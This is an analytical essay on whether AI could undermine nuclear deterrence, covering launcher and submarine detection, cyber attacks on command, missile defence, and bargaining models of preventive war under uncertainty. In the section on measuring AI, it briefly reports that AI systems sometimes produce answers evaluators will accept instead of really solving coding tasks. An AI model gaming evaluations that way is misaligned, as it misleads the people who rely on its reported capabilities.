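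Measures that make crises safer can create a preventive motive while they are being carried out. If one of the countries in the first row of the table starts moving half its warheads to submarines, its rival's cost of striking first will rise from 37 to 74 once the work is finished. A rival that already expects war has a reason to attack before then. The danger is smaller if both countries make the change together, or if the submarines go to sea before anyone knows how many there are.

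## Whether AI could make a disarming nuclear strike possible

First-strike calculations depend on how many weapons would survive an attack, and AI might reduce that number. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker has to find the rival's hidden missiles and submarines and track them until its own weapons arrive. It has to destroy them at almost the same moment as the missiles in silos, keep any surviving weapons from receiving orders to fire, and shoot down whatever the rival still launches.

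American researchers hoped to use AI to make a disarming strike possible long before the technology was ready. In the late 1980s, in the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, they tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 crews to bomb Soviet mobile missiles. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes the project as one of a set of systems that would have severely threatened the Soviet arsenal if they had worked.

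Three decades later, Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was making it harder for countries to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. "Counterforce" means attacks on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Lieber attributes the change to large gains in accuracy and remote sensing.

Advanced AI might do much more to make a disarming strike possible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several "superweapons" that AI might produce, including a "transparent ocean" that exposes submarines, a way to pinpoint every mobile launcher, and a missile shield. James Fearon expects countermeasures to thwart even superintelligent AI, and explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

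### A hundred launchers

Suppose a country keeps its nuclear missiles on 100 mobile launchers. An attacker has a 0.9 chance of finding each launcher and a 0.9 chance of destroying each one it finds. Its chance of destroying each launcher is therefore 0.81, so about 19 survive on average. If the outcomes for the launchers are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.81 to the 100th power, or less than one in a billion.

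| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 19 | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.90 | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37 per cent |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90 per cent |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 99 per cent |

More firepower cannot make up for poor detection. If the attacker fires two missiles instead of one at every launcher it finds, the number of surviving launchers falls from 19 to about 11. Even perfect weapons would leave the 10 it never found. The defender can also build more launchers. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, raising their number from 100 to 200 cuts its chance of destroying them all from 37 to 13 per cent.

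These figures change if failures are correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. Suppose the attacker's software has a 99 per cent chance of detecting launchers despite the defender's camouflage everywhere and a 1 per cent chance of failing everywhere. The average number of survivors is still one, as in the third row, but the attacker now has a 99 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none.

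Losing command can prevent all the surviving launchers from firing. In the first row of the table, retaliation is practically certain. But if an attack on headquarters has an even chance of keeping every surviving crew from firing, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises to about 50 per cent, even though the attacker has found no more launchers.

### Launchers on the road

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which crews hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud. In March 2026 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours how AI might help to find the trucks, repeating an argument from their Foreign Affairs article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine,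 but software could sort them. Developers could train it on photographs of the missile trucks that China parades through Beijing.

Defense One's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers* (2016) describes a $10 million project by American intelligence agencies to teach computers to pick out launcher-shaped objects in images and alert analysts to them.

A single sighting of a mobile launcher is of little use because the launcher can drive away. If it travels at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the warhead arrives after ten minutes, the area is one-ninth as large. Doubling the launcher's speed would make each area four times as large. Fresher sightings and faster weapons would therefore greatly help an attacker that means to bombard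 the whole area. Horowitz and colleagues caution that this need for real-time information limits what machine learning can do for a disarming strike.

Decoys are another cheap defence. Suppose the country parks 900 dummy vehicles among its 100 launchers, and the attacker's software classifies nine in ten vehicles correctly. It will flag 90 real launchers and 90 dummies as launchers. The attacker then aims half its warheads at dummies, and ten real launchers escape. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald examined radar satellites, which can see through cloud and darkness. He found them vulnerable to countermeasures that are cheap or already available, and judged them unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously.

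A defender can also try to fool the software. At one of the workshops that Geist and Lohn drew on, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed. It included a prominent AI researcher who worked on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to produce fakes that another cannot detect. This group thought that such tricks could fool nearly all learning systems, so states could use the tricks to hide their launchers. The resulting failures would also be correlated, since a paint pattern that fools the software once is likely to fool it again.

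### Submarines at sea

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are very quiet compared with the ocean. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew detecting the other. An attacker would have to find every submarine on patrol, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

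AI might help find submarines by combining traces that mean little separately, such as a faint sound, a small disturbance in the magnetic field and a slight wake on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes large constellations of satellites carrying radar, which can sometimes detect the wakes of moving submarines, and lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light. He writes that lidar could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. But lidar needs clear weather, and clouds cover roughly two-thirds of the Earth at any time. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily and that underwater drones would then have to follow the submarines. Winter-Levy doubts that drones could cover even part of an ocean, because most have little endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long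 distances. Some would also have to operate in waters where the enemy could sabotage them.

The US Navy had a temporary advantage of this kind from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Navy never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike. Russian and Chinese submarines now generally stay closer to home, where their navies can protect them.

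Defenders can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's navy could not reach them.

The claim that submarines are becoming vulnerable is disputed even without AI. *New Era or New Error?* (2019), by Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas, objects that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for the claim about American submarines. Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, in which Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the US National Security Council, discusses the possibility of transparent oceans, presents this as a future capability.

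### Destroying everything at once

An attacker that destroyed submarines one at a time would warn the rest. Missiles in silos cannot hide, but some governments plan to launch them on warning, before the attacker's warheads arrive. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could shorten the warning time by firing missiles from submarines on low, flat trajectories, so that they could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. Other weapons would have to reach every mobile launcher and submarine at about the same time.

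AI could help plan and coordinate a disarming strike, but nobody could rehearse it against the real targets. This is Fearon's main objection. The strike would combine thousands of uncertain steps that no one had tested together, so he does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

Suppose simulations give a 0.9999 chance of destroying each launcher, as in the last row of the table. The government may still think there is a one in ten chance that the simulations are badly wrong, perhaps because the rival has decoys the government has never seen. That doubt, which more accurate missiles cannot remove, lowers its confidence in total success from 99 per cent to about 89 per cent.

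Fearon also objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. If a commander tosses a coin in private to choose a launcher's route, no computer can predict the route without data about the toss. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Geist also expects AI to make deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this argument with the fears of Hendrycks and colleagues.

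### Cutting off command

American nuclear command consists of more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars and command posts. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI offers little help against them, because their depth protects them even if an attacker knows where they are.

Cyber attack is the more plausible route. AI systems can already find flaws in software, and Pimpale thinks attackers could use such flaws to confuse or delay a rival's warning systems but probably could not hack those systems outright. Intruders would probably need to keep their access for a long time, and discovery might start a war. They also could not safely test their malware on the real network. Fearon points out that the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons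 before the network recovered.

Defenders can isolate their most important computers from outside networks and protect radio orders with random codes printed on paper. They can also arrange for retaliation without new orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. Geist and Lohn report that the Soviet Union considered a system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, that would have launched missiles automatically if it lost contact with the political leadership. Soviet officials apparently chose a version that passed the decision to commanders in the field.

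In the earlier example, the attacker had an even chance of stopping every surviving launcher from firing by destroying headquarters. Suppose each surviving crew has standing permission to fire without orders and a 50 per cent chance of managing to fire. The chance that nobody fires after headquarters is destroyed is then about one in 20,000.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect governments that fear a disarming strike to consider spreading launch authority among more people, so that they can still retaliate. For the same reason, governments might also build machines that fire unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would greatly raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

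### Intercepting what survives

A missile defence can allow an attacker to escape retaliation even if its strike misses a few launchers. In the first row of the table, about 19 launchers survive. If each fires one missile and the defence has a 0.9 probability of stopping each missile, about two get through on average. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation altogether rises from practically zero to 15 per cent.

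Intercepting an intercontinental missile is very difficult, because it travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and takes only about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Missiles can also release decoys with the same radar and heat signatures as warheads. If 19 missiles each released one warhead and nine convincing decoys, the defence would need 190 interceptors to fire once at every object. AI might predict a missile's path better, distinguish warheads from decoys and help engineers design lighter interceptors. But it would need reliable data about decoys, and rivals can hide their decoys or run misleading missile tests.

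The United States is nevertheless planning a national shield, now named the Golden Dome. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 and that May put its cost at about $175 billion. In March 2026 Winter-Levy gave a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a possible American system that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Pimpale links the Golden Dome to a design with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, similar to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan that the United States abandoned over cost. Such a system requires so many interceptors because each one spends most of its time over parts of the Earth where it isn't needed.

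China and Russia objected to the Golden Dome as destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to avoid missile defences by crossing an ocean by itself, and President Putin announced a test of it in October 2025. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their nuclear forces, including by deploying more strategic weapons. It attributes this to deterrence gaps that each government perceives, so missile defence is probably only part of the reason.

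Some of Russia's countermeasures could make a crisis more dangerous. According to Geist and Lohn, Russian leaders worried that the United States might learn to find their mobile missiles, so they reinvested in large silo missiles with several warheads each. The new missile, Sarmat, would probably not survive a first strike without an experimental defence system around its silo. Russia would therefore be under pressure to fire it early, especially since missiles with several warheads are most useful in a first strike.

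Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Fearon suggests that a desperate government could release underwater drones near ports or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. In 2025 Ukraine hid drones deep inside Russia and used them to attack airfields. AGI might become very good at finding contraband, but an attacker could not be sure it had found every bomb.

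### Whether a leader could outspend its rivals

Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach because of their cost, not because of physical limits. He relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing investment. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country far ahead in AI would get these lower costs while its rival kept paying the old prices.

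The company accounts he cites suggest that a tenfold cut would be difficult. At two rocket firms, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales took another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the remaining 31 to 51 per cent would leave a $10 million interceptor costing $3 million to $5 million. Pimpale expects production costs to fall too, since they include engineers' work and parts that sell for far more than their materials. But they would have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent to bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which would only match the cost of the missile. Research is also a smaller share of the cost when a factory makes thousands of identical interceptors, so AI might save less on them than on rockets.

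Speed could matter more than cost. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI gives one state an advantage with how quickly its rivals adapt. If the advantage comes faster, the rivals' forces are unusually vulnerable for a time. The leading state would still need time to test new systems, train crews and change its plans. Lalwani accepts, however, that a jump to superhuman AI within weeks or months could change their conclusion.

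### How much success would be enough

In the table, a strike fails if any launcher survives, and many scholars of nuclear deterrence would agree with that standard. An attacker that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would still face devastation from the rest. On this view, AI has little effect on deterrence until it makes a perfect strike likely. The US government, however, has long pursued "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Lieber and Press lean the same way, since they want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. For such a government, cutting the number of surviving launchers from 19 to five is a large gain, even though the chance of destroying them all remains small.

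Moral restraint against launching a disarming strike might also weaken. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and produce little fallout, so such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That estimate excludes retaliation, which could still kill millions if a few of the rival's missiles survived and hit cities.

Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue would remain unlikely even if the odds of success improved. He worries more about an intense crisis, in which a better chance of disarming the rival makes a state more willing to strike first.

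### What an AI lead would be worth

AI could give a state a large advantage over its rivals without enabling it to disarm them. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals by other means but those with nuclear weapons can still retaliate, from a "strategic monopoly", in which they cannot. New drones or a cyber weapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure might bring subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly requires a disarming strike, a near-perfect defense against retaliation, or some weapon that nobody has yet imagined.

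Goldstein and Salib think that how much governments fear losing the race to AGI should depend on whether nuclear deterrence will survive it. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, because it cannot safely invade a nuclear power. If deterrence fails, the danger is severe whoever wins. Countries that expect to lose their deterrent will take desperate measures to keep it, and if those measures fail, nothing deters the winner from attacking.

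One suggested measure is to threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile in place and cause a nuclear winter, which would make missile defences irrelevant. This threat seems weak because climate models attribute nuclear winter mainly to soot from burning cities, and an explosion in a remote place would produce far less soot.

Even a small nuclear arsenal can give a country a lot of protection. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Schelling saw a crisis between nuclear powers as a contest over who will bear more risk. Fearon thinks that how much each side cares about the outcome of such a crisis matters at least as much as its strength. AI could make a country richer and its army stronger without making it care more about the outcome.

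This protection covers only what a country would risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They think that if China won the race to AGI, the United States would lose much of its power to intervene abroad but could still defend its own territory. The winner might also start more wars through allies and proxies.

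### What exists and what nobody has built

Some of the technology in this debate is already in use or being tested, but the systems needed for a disarming strike against Russia, China or the United States do not exist.

| Task | In use or under test | Not yet built |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mobile launchers | Software that flags launchers in images | A system that tracks every launcher despite decoys and camouflage |
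| Finding submarines | Sonar and patrols that find some submarines | A network that tracks every submarine on patrol |
| Cutting off command | AI that finds flaws in software | A proven way to silence a whole nuclear force |
| Intercepting missiles | Defences that might stop a few long-range missiles | A shield against a large arsenal |

Lieber and Press wrote mainly about accuracy and sensors that countries already had or were close to having. Pimpale, like Hendrycks and colleagues, makes claims about systems that depend on future advances. Fearon's reply also depends on a forecast, since he has to judge the limits of AGI before anyone has built it, but it has some historical support because nuclear powers have answered many earlier threats to their forces, often with cheap measures.

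Rivals would have years to respond to some of these systems, because they could watch the United States launch thousands of interceptors or fill an ocean with sensors. Pimpale reports that the first satellite of a planned American radar constellation is not due to launch until 2028. Software that extracts more information from the images and signals a country already collects would give rivals much less warning. Winter-Levy thinks a rival might not know such a breakthrough had happened.

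## When a rival's AI capabilities and intentions cannot be observed

A government that cannot tell whether its rival has made a breakthrough in AI has to guess. One of Fearon's explanations for war is private information, meaning facts about strength or resolve that one government knows and the other does not. Another, the commitment problem, can lead to war even between governments that know everything about each other.

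### How private information causes war

In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, the stronger state had a 60 per cent chance of winning, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and both could accept any division that gave the stronger state between 50 and 70. Now suppose the stronger state has secretly tested an AI system that finds gaps in its enemy's air defences, and puts its chance of winning at 85 per cent. After subtracting its losses, it expects 75 from a war. The weaker state doesn't know about the system and will still give up no more than 70, so no division satisfies both. The stronger state's estimate of its own chance of winning, 85 per cent, and the weaker state's, still 40 per cent, add up to 125 per cent. A deal is impossible whenever the excess over 100 per cent is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war as a share of the territory's value. Here the excess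 is 25 percentage points and the combined losses are 20 per cent of the value.

The stronger state could avoid the war by explaining what it knows, but a state without such a system would gain by making the same claim. Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and the weaker state makes the offer. It thinks its rival has an 80 per cent chance of winning with the system and a 60 per cent chance without it. An offer of 70 would satisfy the rival in either case and leave the weaker state 30. An offer of 50 would leave the weaker state 50 if the rival has no system, but would lead to a war worth only 10 to it if the rival has one. If the weaker state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the system exists, the low offer is worth 38 on average, so it will make that offer and accept a 30 per cent risk of war. A rival without the system would receive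 70 instead of 50 if it could convince the weaker state that it had one, so the weaker state discounts such claims.

*War Is in the Error Term* (1999), a reply to Fearon, points out that the uncertainty said to cause wars must also exist between states that do not fight. Otherwise, states could tell which opponents were dangerous and would adjust their offers. In the example, the same weaker state with the same beliefs ends up at peace seven times out of ten. Private information explains how a war can happen, but does little to identify which states will fight each other.

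Leaders can also be overconfident without any secret information to justify it. Brookings gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose excellent railways helped convince its leaders that they could beat France quickly and then turn on Russia. Better knowledge of French forces might not have corrected their mistaken idea of what railways could do in war, and leaders could misjudge AI in the same way.

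### Power shifts that nobody can see

The secret system in the example already exists, but a government may worry more about what its rival is still building. Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. The threat of attack deters investments that adversaries can see, but a government that can hide an investment may try to finish the weapon before they find out.

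Suppose a weapons programme costs a state 5 and brings it 50 if it succeeds. If an adversary discovers the programme and attacks, the programme fails and the state loses a further 30. Assume for now that the adversary attacks only if it has evidence. If the chance of discovery is 70 per cent, building the weapon is worth −11 on average, so the state does not build and the adversary has no reason to attack. If the chance is only 30 per cent, building is worth 21. The state breaks even when the chance of discovery is about 56 per cent.

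When its intelligence is poor, the adversary also has to consider attacking without evidence of a programme. Suppose it loses 10 by attacking, which always ends the programme, and 40 if the programme succeeds. Attacking is then worthwhile if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that a programme exists. But it cannot settle on a fixed policy, because the other state would build if it never attacked on suspicion and would have no reason to build if it always did, which would make the attacks pointless. Both states therefore have to act unpredictably. In this example, the adversary often attacks when it puts the chance of a programme at exactly 25 per cent, and three in four of those attacks hit a country that has none. Game Theory 101's *The Iraq War* calls this "accidental preventive war", which looks foolish afterwards although it was rational at the time.

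*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) applies the argument to the American invasion of 2003. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had shaken the Bush administration's faith that its intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time. They had also made an Iraqi nuclear bomb seem more dangerous, because Iraq might give it to terrorists. After the easy victory of 1991, the administration expected a war against Iraq to bring few losses. North Korea really was building a bomb, but attacking it would have been far more damaging because it could inflict heavy losses on American allies with conventional weapons. Debs and Monteiro connect the decision to invade Iraq with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which treated unlikely but disastrous events as if they were certain. By the reasoning above, attacking on a 1 per cent suspicion makes sense only if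 the war does less than a hundredth of the harm it would prevent if the suspicion were correct.

David Lake, a political scientist replying in the same exchange, doubted that uncertainty caused the war. He thought everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein did little to prove otherwise, apparently because he wanted Iran and Iraq's Shia majority to remain unsure. American officials also left the cost of governing Iraq out of their estimates. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not certain that Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out and doubted that they would detect a later attempt in time. Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, objected that Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations shortly before the fighting began, so imperfect information could not by itself explain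 why the war went ahead.

Lake's objection about cost is the most damaging, because the calculation depends on what the attack would cost. If the attack in the illustration cost 40 instead of 10, no level of suspicion would justify it. If it cost 10 but had only an even chance of ending the programme, the level of suspicion needed to justify it would double to 50 per cent. An attacker who is unsure what its rival has built is likely to be unsure about both the cost of an attack and its chance of success.

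Uncertainty can also discourage war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* criticises models in which states know the coming power shift in advance. If states must instead estimate it from past and present capabilities, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the older models predict. The earlier example of a declining state suggests one reason. The state attacked when it was sure its chance of winning would drop from 0.60 to 0.50 within a year. If it thinks the drop and no change are equally likely, waiting can be worth up to 4.15, compared with 4 for fighting, so it waits. Doubt about a rival's AI programme could therefore make war less likely, provided the doubt is about whether the shift will happen and not about whether it will be even larger than feared.

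### Waiting until the last moment

A government that suspects a weapons programme can also watch it for years. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that sees a rival's nuclear efforts and progress imperfectly. Without a deal to stop the programme, the state attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. Because luck affects both when the programme advances and when the state finds out, the rival may finish a bomb before anyone expects it, or the state may attack a programme that was nowhere near success. Bas and Coe found that the progress of real programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of what happened between states seeking a bomb and states that might have attacked them.

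Once the rival has the weapon, the danger of preventive war passes. Bas and Coe prove in their online appendix that the other state then offers terms that reflect the new balance and the rival accepts them.

Better intelligence about a rival can encourage that rival to start a weapons programme. Suppose a bomb takes five years to build. A state that cannot tell the first year of a rival's programme from the fifth may attack in the first. If its intelligence improves, it can wait until the fifth, so the rival can work safely for four years and hope to finish unnoticed. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes that a policy meant to discourage one country from seeking a bomb may encourage another.

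Monitoring a rival gives a government time to act only if the last visible sign appears long enough before the weapon is finished, and with AI it might not. If a company trains a decisive system in three months and foreign intelligence officers need four months to learn of it, their government finds out too late. It would have to act on earlier, weaker evidence or accept the risk of surprise. That evidence would also be hard to interpret, because most AI work is commercial. But a civilian label has not always protected nuclear facilities. According to the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, many of the programmes that states targeted were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards.

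### What an alarm is worth

Even a fairly good warning sign can mislead if the danger is rare. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is close to a decisive AI capability. Its analysts watch for a sign of this, such as a sudden rise in a laboratory's electricity use. The sign appears 80 per cent of the time when the rival is close and 20 per cent of the time when it is not.

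In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be close in 100, and the indicator would give 80 correct alarms. In the other 900, it would give 180 false ones. Only 80 of the 260 alarms would be correct, so an alarm raises the estimate from 10 to 31 per cent. If the government, like the adversary in the earlier example, strikes whenever its estimate passes 25 per cent, it will strike after every alarm and be wrong about 69 per cent of the time.

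| Situation | Estimate after an alarm | Estimate after no alarm | Strike after an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate of 10 per cent | 31 per cent | 3 per cent | Yes |
| Starting estimate of 5 per cent | 17 per cent | 1 per cent | No |
| Starting estimate of 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 6 per cent | Yes |
| 10 per cent, but only 5 per cent false alarms | 64 per cent | 2 per cent | Yes |
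| 10 per cent, but the rival hides well and the indicator detects only 40 per cent | 18 per cent | 8 per cent | No |

The starting estimate affects the outcome as much as the alarm does. Given the same evidence, a government that began at 7 per cent would hold back, while one that began at 8 per cent would attack. Intelligence agencies have no reliable way to settle such a difference. Friedman (2014) observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgements in international politics are also the most subjective. American officials underestimated the risk of terrorism before 2001 and overestimated the chance that Iraq was seeking weapons of mass destruction in 2003.

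A second alarm helps only if it comes from an independent source. Two independent alarms would raise the estimate from 10 to 64 per cent, but two reports based on the same electricity readings should leave it at 31. With these figures, an independent quiet reading after one alarm returns the estimate to 10 per cent. A government that checks every month and remembers only the alarms will overestimate the danger, because even if the rival is never close, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 per cent.

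### Why AI is hard to measure

In her chapter of a collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps writes that progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and privately owned computers, which outsiders can hardly assess. Companies do most of the leading work, and their plans may differ from their governments', so a foreign government might mistake a company's commercial decision for state policy.

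A company's best system may also be unreleased. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the collection, notes that companies sometimes held back finished models for many months. By 2025, competition had helped cut outside testing before release to a few days or weeks. Shorter testing narrows the gap between what a laboratory has and what the public can see, but a laboratory is not obliged to release a model that is more useful in secret.

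Counting a rival's chips helps in estimating its AI capabilities, because the largest AI systems need enormous computing power and the factories and data centres that supply it are hard to hide. Brundage thinks companies and governments can already make informed estimates of how much computing power others have. But a country can run a data centre in another country, which hides who controls the chips. A laboratory with a quarter of its rival's chips could also match it if its algorithms got four times as much out of each chip, or if it stole a finished model. Brundage cites RAND research which found that leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers.

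A model's capabilities depend partly on the software around it. Programmers can give a model a search engine, a way to keep notes and the ability to make a thousand attempts and select the best. A model that fails a test of cyberattack skills on its own might pass with these additions. An analyst who obtained a copy of a rival's model would therefore still not know what the rival could do with it using more computers and better tools.

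Even evaluators who have access to a model struggle to measure its capabilities. Brundage notes that AI systems sometimes produce what they expect people to accept as the solution to a coding problem, instead of solving it. Evaluators who miss this will overstate what the model can do. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less information than these evaluators.

It is also unclear what a score on software tasks would mean in a war, because no formula converts it into a chance of defeating an air defence system. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its own systems, so it could misjudge its own strength as badly as its rival's.

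The developer shares much of this uncertainty, so that part is not private information in Fearon's sense. If both governments are equally unsure what a new system can do, they may agree that each has about an even chance of winning, and they can still bargain. The danger of war grows if one has run secret trials or if they interpret the same poor evidence differently.

### Concealing a capability or revealing it

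A government that has made a breakthrough could end its rival's uncertainty by demonstrating the new capability. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but it deters nobody because the Americans haven't been told about it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that many real military capabilities stop working once the enemy understands them. In the 1960s the US Navy hid how well it could track Soviet missile submarines, for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the United States needed years to recover part of the advantage.

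In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long advise governments to consider whether a capability is unique and how cheaply the enemy could counter it. They argue that a country is more likely to reveal a capability if it might be able to duplicate it and if its adversary may struggle to respond. According to East German intelligence, a US programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING would have interfered with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret. By contrast, in 1983 the United States published its recordings of Soviet air defence crews after they had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to overhear them was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

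The choice of whether to reveal a secret system can itself lead to war. In the first example, the state with the system put its chance of winning at 85 per cent and expected 75 from fighting. Suppose that revealing the system would let the rival close the gaps in its air defences, and the state's chance of winning would fall back to 60 per cent. The state might then have to accept a deal worth only 50, so it would do better to fight while the system was still secret. A rival that understood this would have reason to fear a state that seemed strangely unwilling to compromise.

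Green and Long's distinction implies that a state should conceal some AI capabilities but can more safely reveal others. A state that has found a particular flaw in its rival's command network should conceal it, since one software update could remove the flaw. A general ability to find such flaws is safer to reveal, because the state could demonstrate it on ordinary commercial software without showing the rival which of its own systems were vulnerable. The United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that they worked while apparently feeding it false information about how. But merely announcing that it had built AGI would deter few of a state's rivals, because states without AGI could announce the same thing.

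Secrecy also confuses the government that keeps it. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which many players were not cleared to know about the most secret programmes. The organisers asked them to trust that certain capabilities existed and would work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust". Officials who know their own AI weapons only in this way could overrate them, or fail to realise how threatening the weapons look to a rival whose spies know more.

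### Whether delay or speed is the greater danger

Kreps thinks the years before AGI arrives, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone", are the most dangerous. During this period, everyone knows that a powerful technology is coming, but nobody knows how close anyone else is. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and limits and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. She argues that reaching AGI sooner would be safer than a long wait if governments could see enough of one another's progress.

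Kreps also thinks AGI could reduce misunderstanding once it existed. Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement. They would build separate systems but agree on how to test them and present their results, so that in a crisis they might start from similar forecasts. She accepts that the systems could give wrong answers and that leaders might trust them too much. She also acknowledges that a country that disclosed its progress while its rival stayed silent could be at a disadvantage.

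Brundage regards the speed of AI progress as the danger. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If change is that fast, a government may believe it has only weeks before a rival can disable its nuclear deterrent or launch an unstoppable cyber attack, and may strike on incomplete information. Brundage doubts that a fast AI race would give governments the many years they had during the Cold War to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to hold talks between their armed forces. He adds that the leading companies' policies let them relax their safeguards if competitors do, so faster competition would also make accidents more likely.

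The disagreement is partly about how shortening the ambiguous period would affect the annual risk of war. If the period lasts 20 years with a 1 per cent chance of war each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Shortening it to five years reduces the total only if the annual risk stays below about 4 per cent. Kreps expects the annual risk to depend mainly on how little governments know about each other, so shortening the period would help. Brundage expects haste to raise the annual risk.

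Fearon's model of preventive war supports Brundage, because a given loss of power is more dangerous when it happens in one year than when it is spread over several. Debs and Monteiro's argument supports Kreps on transparency but not on speed. If governments could see one another's programmes clearly, a slow race would be safer still, since each would have more time to respond. Kreps's case for speed is therefore strongest if secrecy is unavoidable, although her proposal assumes that governments will accept a moderate amount of openness. If Brundage is right about the timing, the pre-AGI period will not last decades.

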